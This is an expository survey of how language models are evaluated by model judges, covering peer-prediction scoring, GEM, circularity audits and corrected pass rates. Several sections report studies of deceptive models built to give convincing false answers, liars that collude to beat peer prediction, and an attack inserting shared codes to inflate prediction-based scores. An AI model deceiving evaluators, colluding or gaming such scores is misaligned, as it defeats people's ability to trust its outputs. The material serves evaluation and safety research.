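*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives an example of judges agreeing on a high score while leaving out a serious problem. A model had written a pitch for a Chinese tutoring company. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. Neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in 2021. When the researchers had the judges recall relevant facts and write their own marking criteria before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini's score stayed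 at 9.9.

Much of the judges' agreement came from sharing a marking scheme. When each judge scored answers by two models using criteria it had written itself, the average correlation between the judges' scores was about 0.24. It rose to about 0.62 when they had to use the same five headings, such as style and structure, while still deciding for themselves what each heading required. Song and colleagues regard most of the agreement as an artefact of the shared headings. A more favourable explanation is that judges with different criteria assess different things, and the headings get them to assess the same things. The experiment had no human scores for comparison, so it can't show which explanation is right.

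The same three judges also scored 100 pieces of writing from each of 32 models. They agreed almost perfectly on the ranking of the models, with an average rho of 0.99, but the models were fairly easy to rank because they ranged from barely coherent to very good. When scoring answers from the same model, the judges tended to agree less if the model was better (rho = −0.51). The correlation between judges was 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model, and above 0.85 for several of the weak models.

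This may be partly arithmetic. If a model's answers are all about equally good, small differences of opinion between judges produce a low correlation. That probably explains the exception at the other end of the table, the base model of Llama 3.1 8B. It was the weakest model and had a correlation of 0.60, although the judges' average scores for it were nearly the same, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. The judges really did disagree about how good DeepSeek-R1 was. Their average scores for it had a standard deviation of 0.63 points, three times the 0.21-point gap between second and fifth place.

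## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

A model scored on agreement with its peers does best by giving the answer it predicts they will give. Suppose it has learned that oxygen is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, but predicts that most of its peers will say silicon. If each match earns a point, its best answer is "silicon". A model that hasn't been trained to maximize this score may still answer "oxygen", but a developer who trains it to raise the score would be teaching it to answer "silicon".

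*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) studied the same problem in product reviews. In its example, a product is equally likely to be good or mediocre, and buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a mediocre one. After a bad experience, a buyer should conclude that the product is probably mediocre, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If the first buyer is paid for matching the next review, she does better by falsely reporting a good experience.

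Their alternative, which they named peer prediction, rewards a forecast instead of a match. The reviewer still reports only her own experience. The organiser works out what her report implies about the next review, then pays her the logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to the review that actually arrives. A bad report implies a 54% chance that the next review is good, and a good report implies a 71% chance. After a bad experience, her expected payments are

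- honest report: 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69
- false report: 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

She loses less if she is honest, and the organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive. But the organiser has to know all the probabilities in the example, and the reviewer has to agree with them.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) scores answers without requiring the organiser to know the respondents' underlying beliefs. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. If 40% answer "oxygen" when the group predicted 25%, each of them scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The 60% who answer "silicon", against a prediction of 75%, each score ln(0.60/0.75) = -0.22 despite being the majority. Respondents still need to share the same underlying beliefs, but someone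 who expects to be in the minority has no reason to hide their answer.

### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. In each round, one candidate supplies the source answer and another supplies the target answer. A separate model, the expert, tries to predict the target. The source earns

score = ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

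with both probabilities coming from the expert. The score is positive if reading the source made the target less surprising. The algorithm repeats this for every pair of candidates and every expert, and adds up the results. The expert never grades an answer, so it doesn't need to know which one is right.

The expert reads three earlier questions with answers by "Alice" and "Bob", then a new question with Alice's answer. A program measures the probability that the expert assigns to Bob's answer, then measures it again with Alice's answers removed. The published pseudocode also pairs each answer with itself, while the proofs leave those pairs out. An evaluator should leave them out too, because any answer predicts itself almost perfectly.

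Suppose the expert expects 20% of candidates to answer "oxygen" and 80% to answer "silicon". If the source answers "oxygen", the expert raises its estimate of the chance that the target will too from 20% to 40%. If the source answers "silicon", the expert lowers that estimate to 15%. A vague answer from the source, such as "one of the common elements", leaves it at 20%.

| Source's answer | Score if the target is "oxygen" | Score if the target is "silicon" |
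|---|---|---|
| "Oxygen" | ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.69 | ln(0.60/0.80) = −0.29 |
| "One of the common elements" | 0 | 0 |
| "Silicon" | ln(0.15/0.20) = −0.29 | ln(0.85/0.80) = 0.06 |

A candidate that believes the answer is oxygen, and shares the expert's beliefs, estimates a 40% chance that the target will agree. Its expected score is 0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 0.29 = 0.10 for "oxygen", 0 for the vague answer and −0.08 for "silicon". Plain agreement scoring would have favored "silicon", which matches the target 60% of the time.

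Matching a rare answer scores far higher than matching a common one, so a minority answer can win. If three of five candidates answer "silicon" and two answer "oxygen", the "oxygen" answers average −0.04 and the "silicon" answers −0.11. But a correct answer can still lose if only one candidate gives it. With one "oxygen" answer and four "silicon" answers, "oxygen" averages −0.29 and "silicon" −0.03.

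### When honesty pays

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all candidates and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers go together, it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, meaning that no candidate can expect to gain by being the only one to change. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, which implies that a candidate can only lose information by altering its answer without learning anything new. Because the average score measures how much information the source carries about the target, vague answers lower it, as lies do.

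Honesty here means reporting what one believes, even if it is false. In the example, a candidate that believes the answer is silicon has an expected score of 0.01 if it answers "silicon" and −0.14 if it answers "oxygen". The method therefore encourages the candidate to report its mistaken belief, but not to correct it.

The assumption of shared beliefs is unrealistic, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Their second theorem lets beliefs differ, provided that everyone's beliefs come from the same population and the pool is large. A candidate can then gain at most a small amount ε by lying, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of candidates and the number of experts are each at least

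(16(I + L)/ε) × ln((I + L)/ε + k/δ)

Here k is the number of possible answers, I limits how much one answer can change the probability of another, and L limits how far two models' probabilities can differ. Both limits are natural logarithms, so a value of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7.

With I = L = 1, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 1,500 candidates and the same number of experts. In the oxygen example, an ε of 0.1 is about as large as the entire advantage of honesty over vagueness. The formula covers the worst case, so a smaller pool may be enough in practice, but the theorem gives little assurance about a peer interview with five models.

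Both theorems also apply to candidates that try to maximise their score, which most models don't do. Experiments are needed to find out whether the scores can identify honest answers from ordinary models.

### Weak experts and deceptive models

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and hid the correct answers from the scoring method. In the main test, the candidates were copies of one model, with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters. Some copies were told to answer informatively and others to give false but convincing answers. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. For comparison, the experts also acted as ordinary judges and marked each answer from 1 to 10.

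When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, ordinary judges' marks were a worse guide to honesty than random guessing. Judging deceptive candidates is harder than ranking honest ones with more knowledge than the judge, because deceptive candidates give wrong answers designed to look right. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the candidates were over 100 times larger than the expert.

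Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A weak juror depends more on a witness than a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone, so a lie damages the weak juror's predictions more and the liar loses more points. The pattern also held with candidates from three developers and with MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people through training on human feedback, without being instructed to deceive.

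The advantage of a small expert looks less general in a second set of results. Each expert scored an honest and a deceptive copy of each of six models. The table shows the share of questions on which the honest copy scored higher, where chance is 50%.

| Expert | Average over six models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 0.36B | 70% | 54% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 73% | 67% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% | 58% | 79% |
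| Qwen2.5 3B | 58% | 44% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 66% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 53% | 67% |

One of the two largest experts has the best average, and the other ranks second from last. The 44% figure came from the 3B expert scoring the larger Qwen2.5 7B. Choosing the right expert seems to matter at least as much as choosing a small one.

Qiu and colleagues also used the scores for training. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7B judge, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. The answers came from four copies of Llama, only one of which was told to deceive, so the pool had a clear honest majority.

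Spotting honest mistakes is harder than spotting lies. With a 0.5B expert, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With a 7B expert it was −0.16, so higher-scoring answers were less often right. A model of the same size used as an ordinary judge achieved 0.24. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain a negative one. If the candidates are honest and a competent judge is available, asking the judge directly is probably better.

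The method also works much better in some subjects than in others. Qiu and colleagues found that average scores and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest this is because models' prior beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. A question about the Earth's crust could count as either science or general knowledge.

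### Shared lies and shared mistakes

In a conference talk, Qiu and colleagues asked the audience how many times a small circle turns as it rolls around one with three times its radius, and then what most people would answer. The correct answer is 4, but 3 is tempting. Someone who knows this can often guess that others will say 3, while someone who says 3 is unlikely to predict 4. The intuition behind the method is that a well-informed source helps predict a badly informed target, but not the other way round.

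The formula doesn't capture that asymmetry. If the expert's probabilities are consistent, Bayes' rule implies that A's answer improves the prediction of B's exactly as much as B's improves the prediction of A's. In the oxygen example, both mixed pairs score −0.29. If the only two candidates are an honest one and a liar, they should therefore tie on every question. The honest copies usually won, so the difference must come from inconsistencies in the expert's probabilities, or from pairing answers with themselves if the program did that, and the theorems don't explain either effect.

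With two honest and two deceptive candidates, the mixed pairs cancel out. The honest side wins if its two answers predict each other better than the two lies do. That is likely when each liar invents its own story, but not when they tell the same one.

In a test of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, with Mistral 7B as the expert, a single liar scored below the honest copies, but liars scored higher when at least half the group lied. With the 0.36B expert, the honest copies still scored higher when half the group lied, and the results were mixed when three of the four did. Qiu and colleagues note that their theorems cover only one candidate deviating alone, and that collusion remains an open problem. Miller and colleagues suggested waiting until the reports are in to choose whom to compare each reviewer with, which makes it harder for two reviewers to collude.

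A precaution against collusion wouldn't help with correlated errors, which can occur without any agreement between models. A developer that enters three versions of one model also gives each version an advantage, because it can probably predict the other two versions' answers well. An evaluator can reduce this advantage by never pairing related models, but can't remove misconceptions that all the models share.

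Dishonest answers can also earn the top score. If every candidate swapped "oxygen" and "silicon", and the expert accounted for the swap, their answers would predict one another just as well, so they would all score the same as before. The theorem guarantees only that no other equilibrium scores higher than honesty. Such a perfect swap is unlikely to arise by accident. A more likely problem is that a model has information about its peers beyond what its own answer reveals.

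Miller and colleagues give the example of an employee who has an opinion about a plan and also a good idea of what the boss will think of it. No scoring rule can fully separate the two, so the employee becomes something of a yes-man. A language model that has read a lot of other models' writing is in a similar position.

Even when the method works, its scores only rank the candidates. A candidate's total depends on the expert and the other candidates, so it doesn't show how often a model is right. Qiu and colleagues propose turning the comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and call the result an absolute ranking, but Elo ratings, like Bradley–Terry scores, measure only the gaps between players. Qiu and colleagues also recommend choosing the expert by trying several on questions with known answers, so a method designed to work without ground truth still needs some for setup.

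### GEM and its successors

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues had already used the same formula for a different purpose in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024). Their method, GEM, scores a candidate's text by how much it helps a language model predict another text about the same thing, such as a second review of the same research paper. Unlike in Qiu and colleagues' design, the second text normally comes from a person, who doesn't have to be an expert. GEM first has a model rewrite both texts in a standard style, so that similar style doesn't count as shared content. A variant, GEM-S, also shows the predicting model a summary of the paper, both with and without the candidate's text, so that a review gets no credit for repeating the summary.

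GEM's scores for students' reviews of one another's project proposals had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with an instructor's grades, compared with 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for GPT-4o acting as an ordinary judge. GPT-4o agreed slightly more with the instructor but was easier to fool. Replacing real conference reviews with fake ones that Claude wrote from only the paper's abstract raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.72 standard deviations, but lowered GEM's by 0.19 and GEM-S's by 0.57. Adding meaningless sentences also raised GPT-4o's scores slightly but not GEM's.

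Several large models outscored human reviewers on GEM, perhaps because they thoroughly restated the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had already listed. The human reviewers scored highest on GEM-S, which gives no credit for those points. A predictable answer can therefore score well without containing much judgement.

Xu and colleagues warn that GEM needs some original human writing. If every comparison review came from GPT-4o, GEM might unfairly rank GPT-4o first. A peer interview in which only models write answers lacks this protection.

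Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replaced the word probabilities with a simpler question. A model sees two answers and decides whether they are about the same source text. The score is

share of matching pairs it recognises + share of mismatched pairs it rejects − 1

If the grading model recognises 90% of the matching pairs and rejects 80% of the others, the score is 0.7. Generic answers score near zero because they could be about anything, which makes matching pairs hard to tell from the others.

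They tested this on translations, summaries and peer reviews, with about 30 versions of each response, some faithful and some deliberately misleading or lazy. GPT-4o-mini clearly separated good versions from bad in all ten sets of tasks when it answered the matching question, but in only four when it had to pick the better response without a reference. When picking between peer reviews, it preferred the bad versions. With a reference, it succeeded in nine of the ten sets, so the new method mainly helps when no reference exists.

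They also tested an attack that the data-processing inequality doesn't rule out. They inserted short codes derived from the source into each response. The codes are meaningless to a reader, but two responses to the same source share them. This raised the scores from all three prediction-based methods and lowered the ordinary judge's scores. For summaries of Reddit posts, the next table gives the chance that a method scores a pair of faithful summaries above a pair containing a bad one.

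| Method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Matching question | 77% | 71% |
| GEM-style score | 69% | 55% |
| Ordinary judge with a reference | 66% | 54% |

The matching question was the most resistant to attack, but Robertson and Koyejo didn't test it on candidates that had learned to maximise their overlap with others. On peer reviews, the matching question scored only 54% even without an attack.

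*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with GEM, revisits the problem. Across peer review, summaries and question answering, ordinary model judges agreed best with human ratings but were vulnerable to manipulation. The most robust method split the comparison text into separate claims and asked a model whether the candidate's text supported each one. It then subtracted the support for claims from an unrelated text, which removes credit for generic statements. The paper also shows that the theoretical guarantee is limited by estimation error. If the estimated score can be wrong by up to ε on average, manipulation can still raise it by up to 2ε, and the estimates are likely to be worst for unusual manipulated texts.

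Rewarding agreement may be safe when judges rank answers. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) proves that honest ranking is the best strategy when the reward is pairwise agreement with a randomly chosen peer, measured by Kendall's tau. The proof assumes that a judge's own ranking is a good guide to other judges' rankings, which holds in a broad class of models of how people rank things. A model judge would not fit that assumption if it preferred the shorter of two answers but could predict that its peers favour long ones.

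## Testing for circularity and anchoring scores outside the models

Scores built from agreement or prediction can rank models, but they can't measure how often a model is right. Measuring that requires an anchor, meaning evidence from outside the group, such as human marks or the result of running a program. Anchors cost money, so it makes sense to do the cheap checks first and skip human marking for any score that fails one.

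### Recording who did what

The audit starts with a record of which model and version wrote each question, wrote its answer key, graded each answer and decided which questions to discard. The record should also state how each candidate is related to those models: the same model, the same family, trained on the other's output, or no known connection. A reader can often reconstruct much of this record from a published paper. For *COMPLEXIF*, the record would show that the top-ranked model also wrote the tasks.

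The evaluator should stop if nobody can say where the answer key came from, or if a candidate or a related model both wrote the key and graded the answers. An unrelated model or a person can regrade those answers against a checked key, but until then the candidate's score isn't comparable with the other candidates' scores.

### Rotating the roles

Before changing any roles, the evaluator should run the same test twice, because a judge may grade the same answer differently each time. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges, which has three parts: testing whether a judge repeats its own scores, comparing it with human experts, and using more than one judge. Large swings between runs suggest that the marking instructions are ambiguous. As Lagonsin describes it, the guidance deals only with judges, so a test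 could pass all three parts even if the top-ranked model had written the questions.

The next step is to have each model take a turn writing the questions, then judging, while the candidates stay the same. Trying every combination of five authors and five judges takes 25 runs, but changing one role at a time takes only nine. Names should be hidden and the order of answers balanced throughout.

Checks for circularity should focus on the comparison the evaluator wants to publish, because a high correlation between whole rankings can hide a reversal at the top. It would have done so in *RankJudge*, where each of the two author models ranked much higher on its own test. If A beats B under one author or judge but loses under another, and the difference is larger than the variation between repeat runs, the score doesn't support the claim that A is better. Other parts of the ranking may still be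 sound.

### Removing one family at a time

Rotation needs new runs, but an evaluator can remove a model family using the data already collected. The evaluator drops every question, answer key and grade that came from one family, recalculates the ranking, then restores that family and drops the next.

Suppose a candidate leads its rival by 4 points on 500 questions, 100 of which its own family wrote. Without those 100, it leads by only 1 point, so it must have led by 16 points on its family's questions, and they supplied most of its advantage. But removing any 100 questions would change the lead a little. To measure this, the evaluator can remove a random 100 from the full set, and repeat this several hundred times. If removing the family's questions shifts the lead by more than 95% of the random removals do, the original lead shouldn't be used.

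Removing a judge can also show how it affects the ranking of models outside its family. If two unrelated candidates swap places when a third developer's judge is removed, their order depended on that judge's preferences or mistakes.

A ranking can survive both rotation and removal and still be wrong, because neither step exposes a mistake that every family makes.

### Planting known answers

Mixing in some answers already known to be right or wrong can catch mistakes that all the models share. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, did this with 21 automated evaluators that monitor its products' replies. Only 0.6% of their flags had pointed to real problems. The company softened the marking criteria, changed some of the judge models, and flagged a reply only when repeated runs of the judge all failed it. The share of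 correct flags rose to 49%. The company then checked that the evaluators hadn't become too lenient by giving them a set of invented, egregious failures, and they caught every one.

That result suggests that judges catch gross failures, but they may still miss subtle errors. To check whether they can rank two good models, the evaluator needs to plant subtle errors too. One way is to change a single fact in a correct answer while keeping its length and layout, so that judges can't use style to spot the error. The evaluator can also plant mistakes in the answer key. If someone puts "silicon" in the key and no judge objects, the judges will probably miss real mistakes in the key too.

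*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes judges that were too lenient, whereas MagicSchool's were too strict. Taken together, its 14 models accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, but rejecting feedback whenever at least four models objected reduced it to 2.8%. MagicSchool instead required unanimity before failing an answer, and neither organisation could have chosen its rule sensibly without known answers to test it against.

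A judge that passes 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones shrinks a true 20-point gap between candidates to about 4 points. The evaluator should stop if the judge passes planted wrong answers about as often as right ones, or if it misses a kind of error the test is meant to find. Even a judge that catches all 50 planted errors could plausibly miss 6% of errors like them.

### Marking a random sample

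Planted answers may be easier or harder to judge than the candidate's real answers, so the last step is to have people or programs mark a random sample of the real ones. A computer should pick the sample, because people tend to pick interesting cases. Human markers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, and at least two people should mark some of the same answers. If the candidates' scores differ by fewer answers than the markers disagree on, the marking scheme isn't clear enough to show which candidate is better.

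Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* warns that reporting only how often a judge agrees with the human markers can make a judge that passes nearly everything look better than it is. Google's October guidance therefore recommends measures such as kappa, which correct for agreement by chance.

Even a careful judge can agree with people most of the time and get the score badly wrong. *Beyond Case Law* has an example from a test of legal questions, in which people checked a model's grades for GPT-4o's answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports these shares of all answers:

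| | People say right | People say wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge says wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers. But the judge passed 62.1% of them and people passed 72.0%, so GPT-4o scored about 10 points lower with the judge. The judge tended to fail answers that were accurate but lacked detail.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the truth on a share r of the answers, its pass rate can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. At 88% agreement, the error can reach 12 points in either direction, so the judge is certain to rank two candidates correctly only if their true pass rates differ by more than 24 points. That is the worst case, in which the judge's errors all raise one candidate's score and all lower the other's. An evaluator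 should still stop using raw scores when the bias measured in the sample is as large as the gap between candidates.

### Correcting a pass rate

Once people have marked a sample, the evaluator can estimate what the pass rate would have been without the judge's mistakes. Let s be the share of right answers that the judge passes, f the share of wrong answers that it passes, and p its overall pass rate. If the candidate's true accuracy is θ, then

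p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

and rearranging gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges.

Suppose a judge passes 78% of a candidate's answers. On the human-marked sample, it passes 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The corrected rate is

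(0.78 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.74

The raw score is 4 points too high. The same judge would underrate a candidate whose true score is above 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%, because it would have few wrong answers to pass and many right ones to fail. It also shrinks every true gap between candidates to 65% of its real size, because it passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a difference of 65 points.

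Now suppose the 30% came from another model's answers, and this candidate makes more convincing mistakes, so the judge passes 45% of its wrong answers. The corrected rate becomes

(0.78 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.66

The choice of error rate can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose a rival model has a raw pass rate of 76% and a true accuracy of 71%, and the judge actually passes 30% of its wrong answers. The rival is 5 points ahead in true accuracy, but the raw scores put it 2 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the 30% rate puts it 3 points behind.

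Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro. These are the values of s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones:

| Subject | Judge | On Gemma's answers | On Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
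| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Mistral Large had the same trouble, so a family link between judge and candidate can't be the whole explanation. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, one comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

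Evaluators therefore have to measure the judge's error rates separately for each candidate. This makes the method much less attractive, because they can't mark one sample and reuse it for every new release. Fiedler suggests that reuse may be reasonable once checks show that the judge treats a particular set of models alike. Error rates can also differ between kinds of answer, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of the correction that accounts for this.

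### How much 200 marks can settle

The corrected 74% is only as precise as the sample behind it. A random sample of 200 would contain about 148 right answers and 52 wrong ones. With only 52 wrong answers, the 30% is itself uncertain by about 12 points either way. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of answers graded by the judge alone, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the human-marked sample. If n is very large, the first term disappears, and the rest comes to 0.0011. The square root is 0.033, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±6.4 points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 80%.

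Having the judge grade more answers doesn't help beyond that point, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also notes, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample. With a worse judge, where f is 45%, the estimate falls to 66% and the margin grows to ±9.4 points. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) concludes that its 48 marked answers per condition were too few for a precise corrected figure.

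The evaluator would have got a slightly more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. If people pass 148 of 200 randomly chosen answers, that gives an estimate of 74%, with a margin of ±6.1 points. The correction uses the human marks only to estimate the judge's error rates, and discards the fact that 148 of the answers were right. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, and for all seven, human marks alone would have been more precise than the corrected scores. On AlpacaEval, where the judging was easier, one judge's corrected scores were more precise than human marks alone.

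### Combining human marks with model grades

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same marks. The judge grades everything, people mark a random sample, and the evaluator adjusts the judge's overall pass rate by its average error on the sample:

estimate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

If the judge passes 156 of the 200 sampled answers and people pass 148, its pass rate is 4 points too high. Subtracting 4 points from 78% gives 74%, as before. The margin is smaller because much of the luck in sampling affects both rates and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For example, if the sample happens to contain easy questions, both people and the judge will pass more answers.

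A refined version decides how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

The formula gives the human rate alone when λ = 0 and matches the basic method when λ = 1. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human marks, and here it is about 0.73. Suppose the sample is unusually easy, so that people pass 76% of it and the judge passes 80% of it but only 78% overall. The formula multiplies the judge's 2-point difference by 0.73 and subtracts the result from the human rate, which gives 74.5%.

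Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even the basic version is more precise than correcting by error rates when the samples are large, and that the refined version is as precise as any method of this general kind for right-or-wrong marks. Their formulas give these 95% margins for the worked example, with 200 human marks:

| Method | Judge grades 1,000 more answers | Judge grades a huge number |
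|---|---|---|
| Human marks alone | ±6.1 points | ±6.1 points |
| Correction by error rates | ±7.5 | ±6.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.3 | ±4.7 |
| Refined version | ±4.7 | ±4.4 |

The older correction, which uses the judge's error rates, is still useful when the marked sample isn't random. If the evaluator chose 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the judge would pass 62.5% of them, 12.5 points too many. Prediction-powered inference would subtract 12.5 points from the overall rate and give 65.5%, which is far too low. The older correction would still give 74%, because the mix of right and wrong answers doesn't affect s or f. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason, though it still requires the judge to have the same error rates on the chosen answers as on the candidate's own.

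### Why the saving is at most half

In the worked example, 200 human marks and a huge number of model grades are about as precise as 380 human marks. Dorner and colleagues prove that the number of human marks can't go much further than that when a judge evaluates a model as good as itself. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the judge can multiply the value of the human marks by at most

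1 / (1 − ρ²)

For right-or-wrong scores, they show that ρ² is at most 0.5 whenever the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the candidate's true score. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can reduce the number of human marks needed by at most half. This limit applies to every unbiased method that relies on randomly sampled marks, however many answers the judge grades.

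This condition is usually shortened to "no more accurate than the candidate", which is exactly right for questions with two options. On other tasks, the condition compares how often the judge marks correctly with how often the candidate answers correctly, which is a fair comparison of ability only if marking is about as hard as answering.

The limit exists because a good candidate makes few mistakes, and a judge that is no better makes at least as many. Suppose the candidate gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge gives 50 wrong verdicts. If half of those verdicts pass a wrong answer and half fail a right one, the judge fails 50 answers, and only 25 of them are wrong. With such a judge, 200 human marks are only as informative as about 260 would be without it.

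The judge in the worked example marks 88% of answers correctly and the candidate scores 74%, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the general formula still gives a factor of only 1.9. Similarly, in Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, right-or-wrong verdicts produced a saving of more than half only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the saving slightly.

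The limit is higher when checking is easier than answering. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the candidate, the maximum factor becomes 2/ε, so a judge that makes a quarter as many could in principle make each human mark as informative as eight. Giving the judge a verified solution or a way to run code may give it this kind of advantage on some tasks.

Because of the bound, using a judge rarely changes the scale of the budget. Estimating a 74% pass rate to within 3 points takes about 820 human marks without a judge and about 430 with the judge in the example. At $2.44 per answer, the price of a human marker in the LLM-as-an-Interviewer study, the cost falls from about $2,000 to $1,050. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a RAND tool for testing judges, cites evidence that a simple judge with a marking scheme does as well as more complex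 ones, so extra money is probably better spent on human marks than on a more elaborate judge.

### Choosing an anchor

| Anchor | Cost | Reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | Low per answer once written | Code, calculations, games, simulations | Tests can miss errors |
| Formal proofs | Low to check, often high to set up | Mathematics and precisely stated properties of software | The formal statement may not match the question |
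| Later outcomes | Low, but slow | Forecasts and decisions with measurable results | Luck |
| Expert marking | High per answer | Almost anything an expert understands | Experts disagree and can be misled |

Executable tests are the best choice where they exist, because a computer can run them on every answer without a model judge. A program can still pass its tests and be wrong. If the candidate model or a related one wrote the tests, they may also miss the cases the candidate overlooked, which makes the evaluation circular again.

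A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so it doesn't matter which model wrote the proof. But someone has to translate the question into the checker's language, and if the translation is wrong, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. When a model translates the question, a person should read the formal statement and its definitions, which are often much shorter than the proof.

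Unlike the other anchors, an outcome that occurs after the candidate answers can't have leaked into the candidate's training data. But a single outcome is weak evidence of skill. It takes several hundred resolved questions to distinguish a forecaster that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 65% of the time, and a newer model may have replaced both by the time those questions resolve.

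Expert marking works for the widest range of questions, and good reference material can make it cheaper. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the paper's authors marked the legal answers, with the official answer and relevant documents for each question. They agreed closely (kappa = 0.88) without needing specialist legal training. Replacing experts with cheaper markers who lack such material is riskier. Dorner and colleagues point out that their bound applies to any unreliable marker, including people.

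### Tasks with no anchor

For some work, there is no test, proof or timely outcome to check it against, and no expert can mark it reliably. Bowman describes a case close to this, in which a cancer compound is proposed for reasons too subtle for users to assess, at least until someone tries it. The evaluator can still check details, such as whether the cited papers exist and the arithmetic is right. These checks can reveal errors, but passing them all doesn't show that the proposal is good.

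Another option is to measure the judge's error rates on a similar task with known answers and assume they also apply to the new task. Fiedler's results suggest this assumption is risky. On Gemma 3's answers, Mistral Large's value of s − f was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology, although both sets of questions came from the same benchmark. A judge's record in textbook chemistry may likewise be a poor guide to the accuracy of its verdicts on new drugs.

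Removing a known bias can also make a judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that removes a judge's preference for longer answers. The method helped where length was irrelevant to quality. But it made the judge worse at finding the best summaries in a collection where people also tended to score longer ones higher. Without human scores, an evaluator can't tell which case applies.

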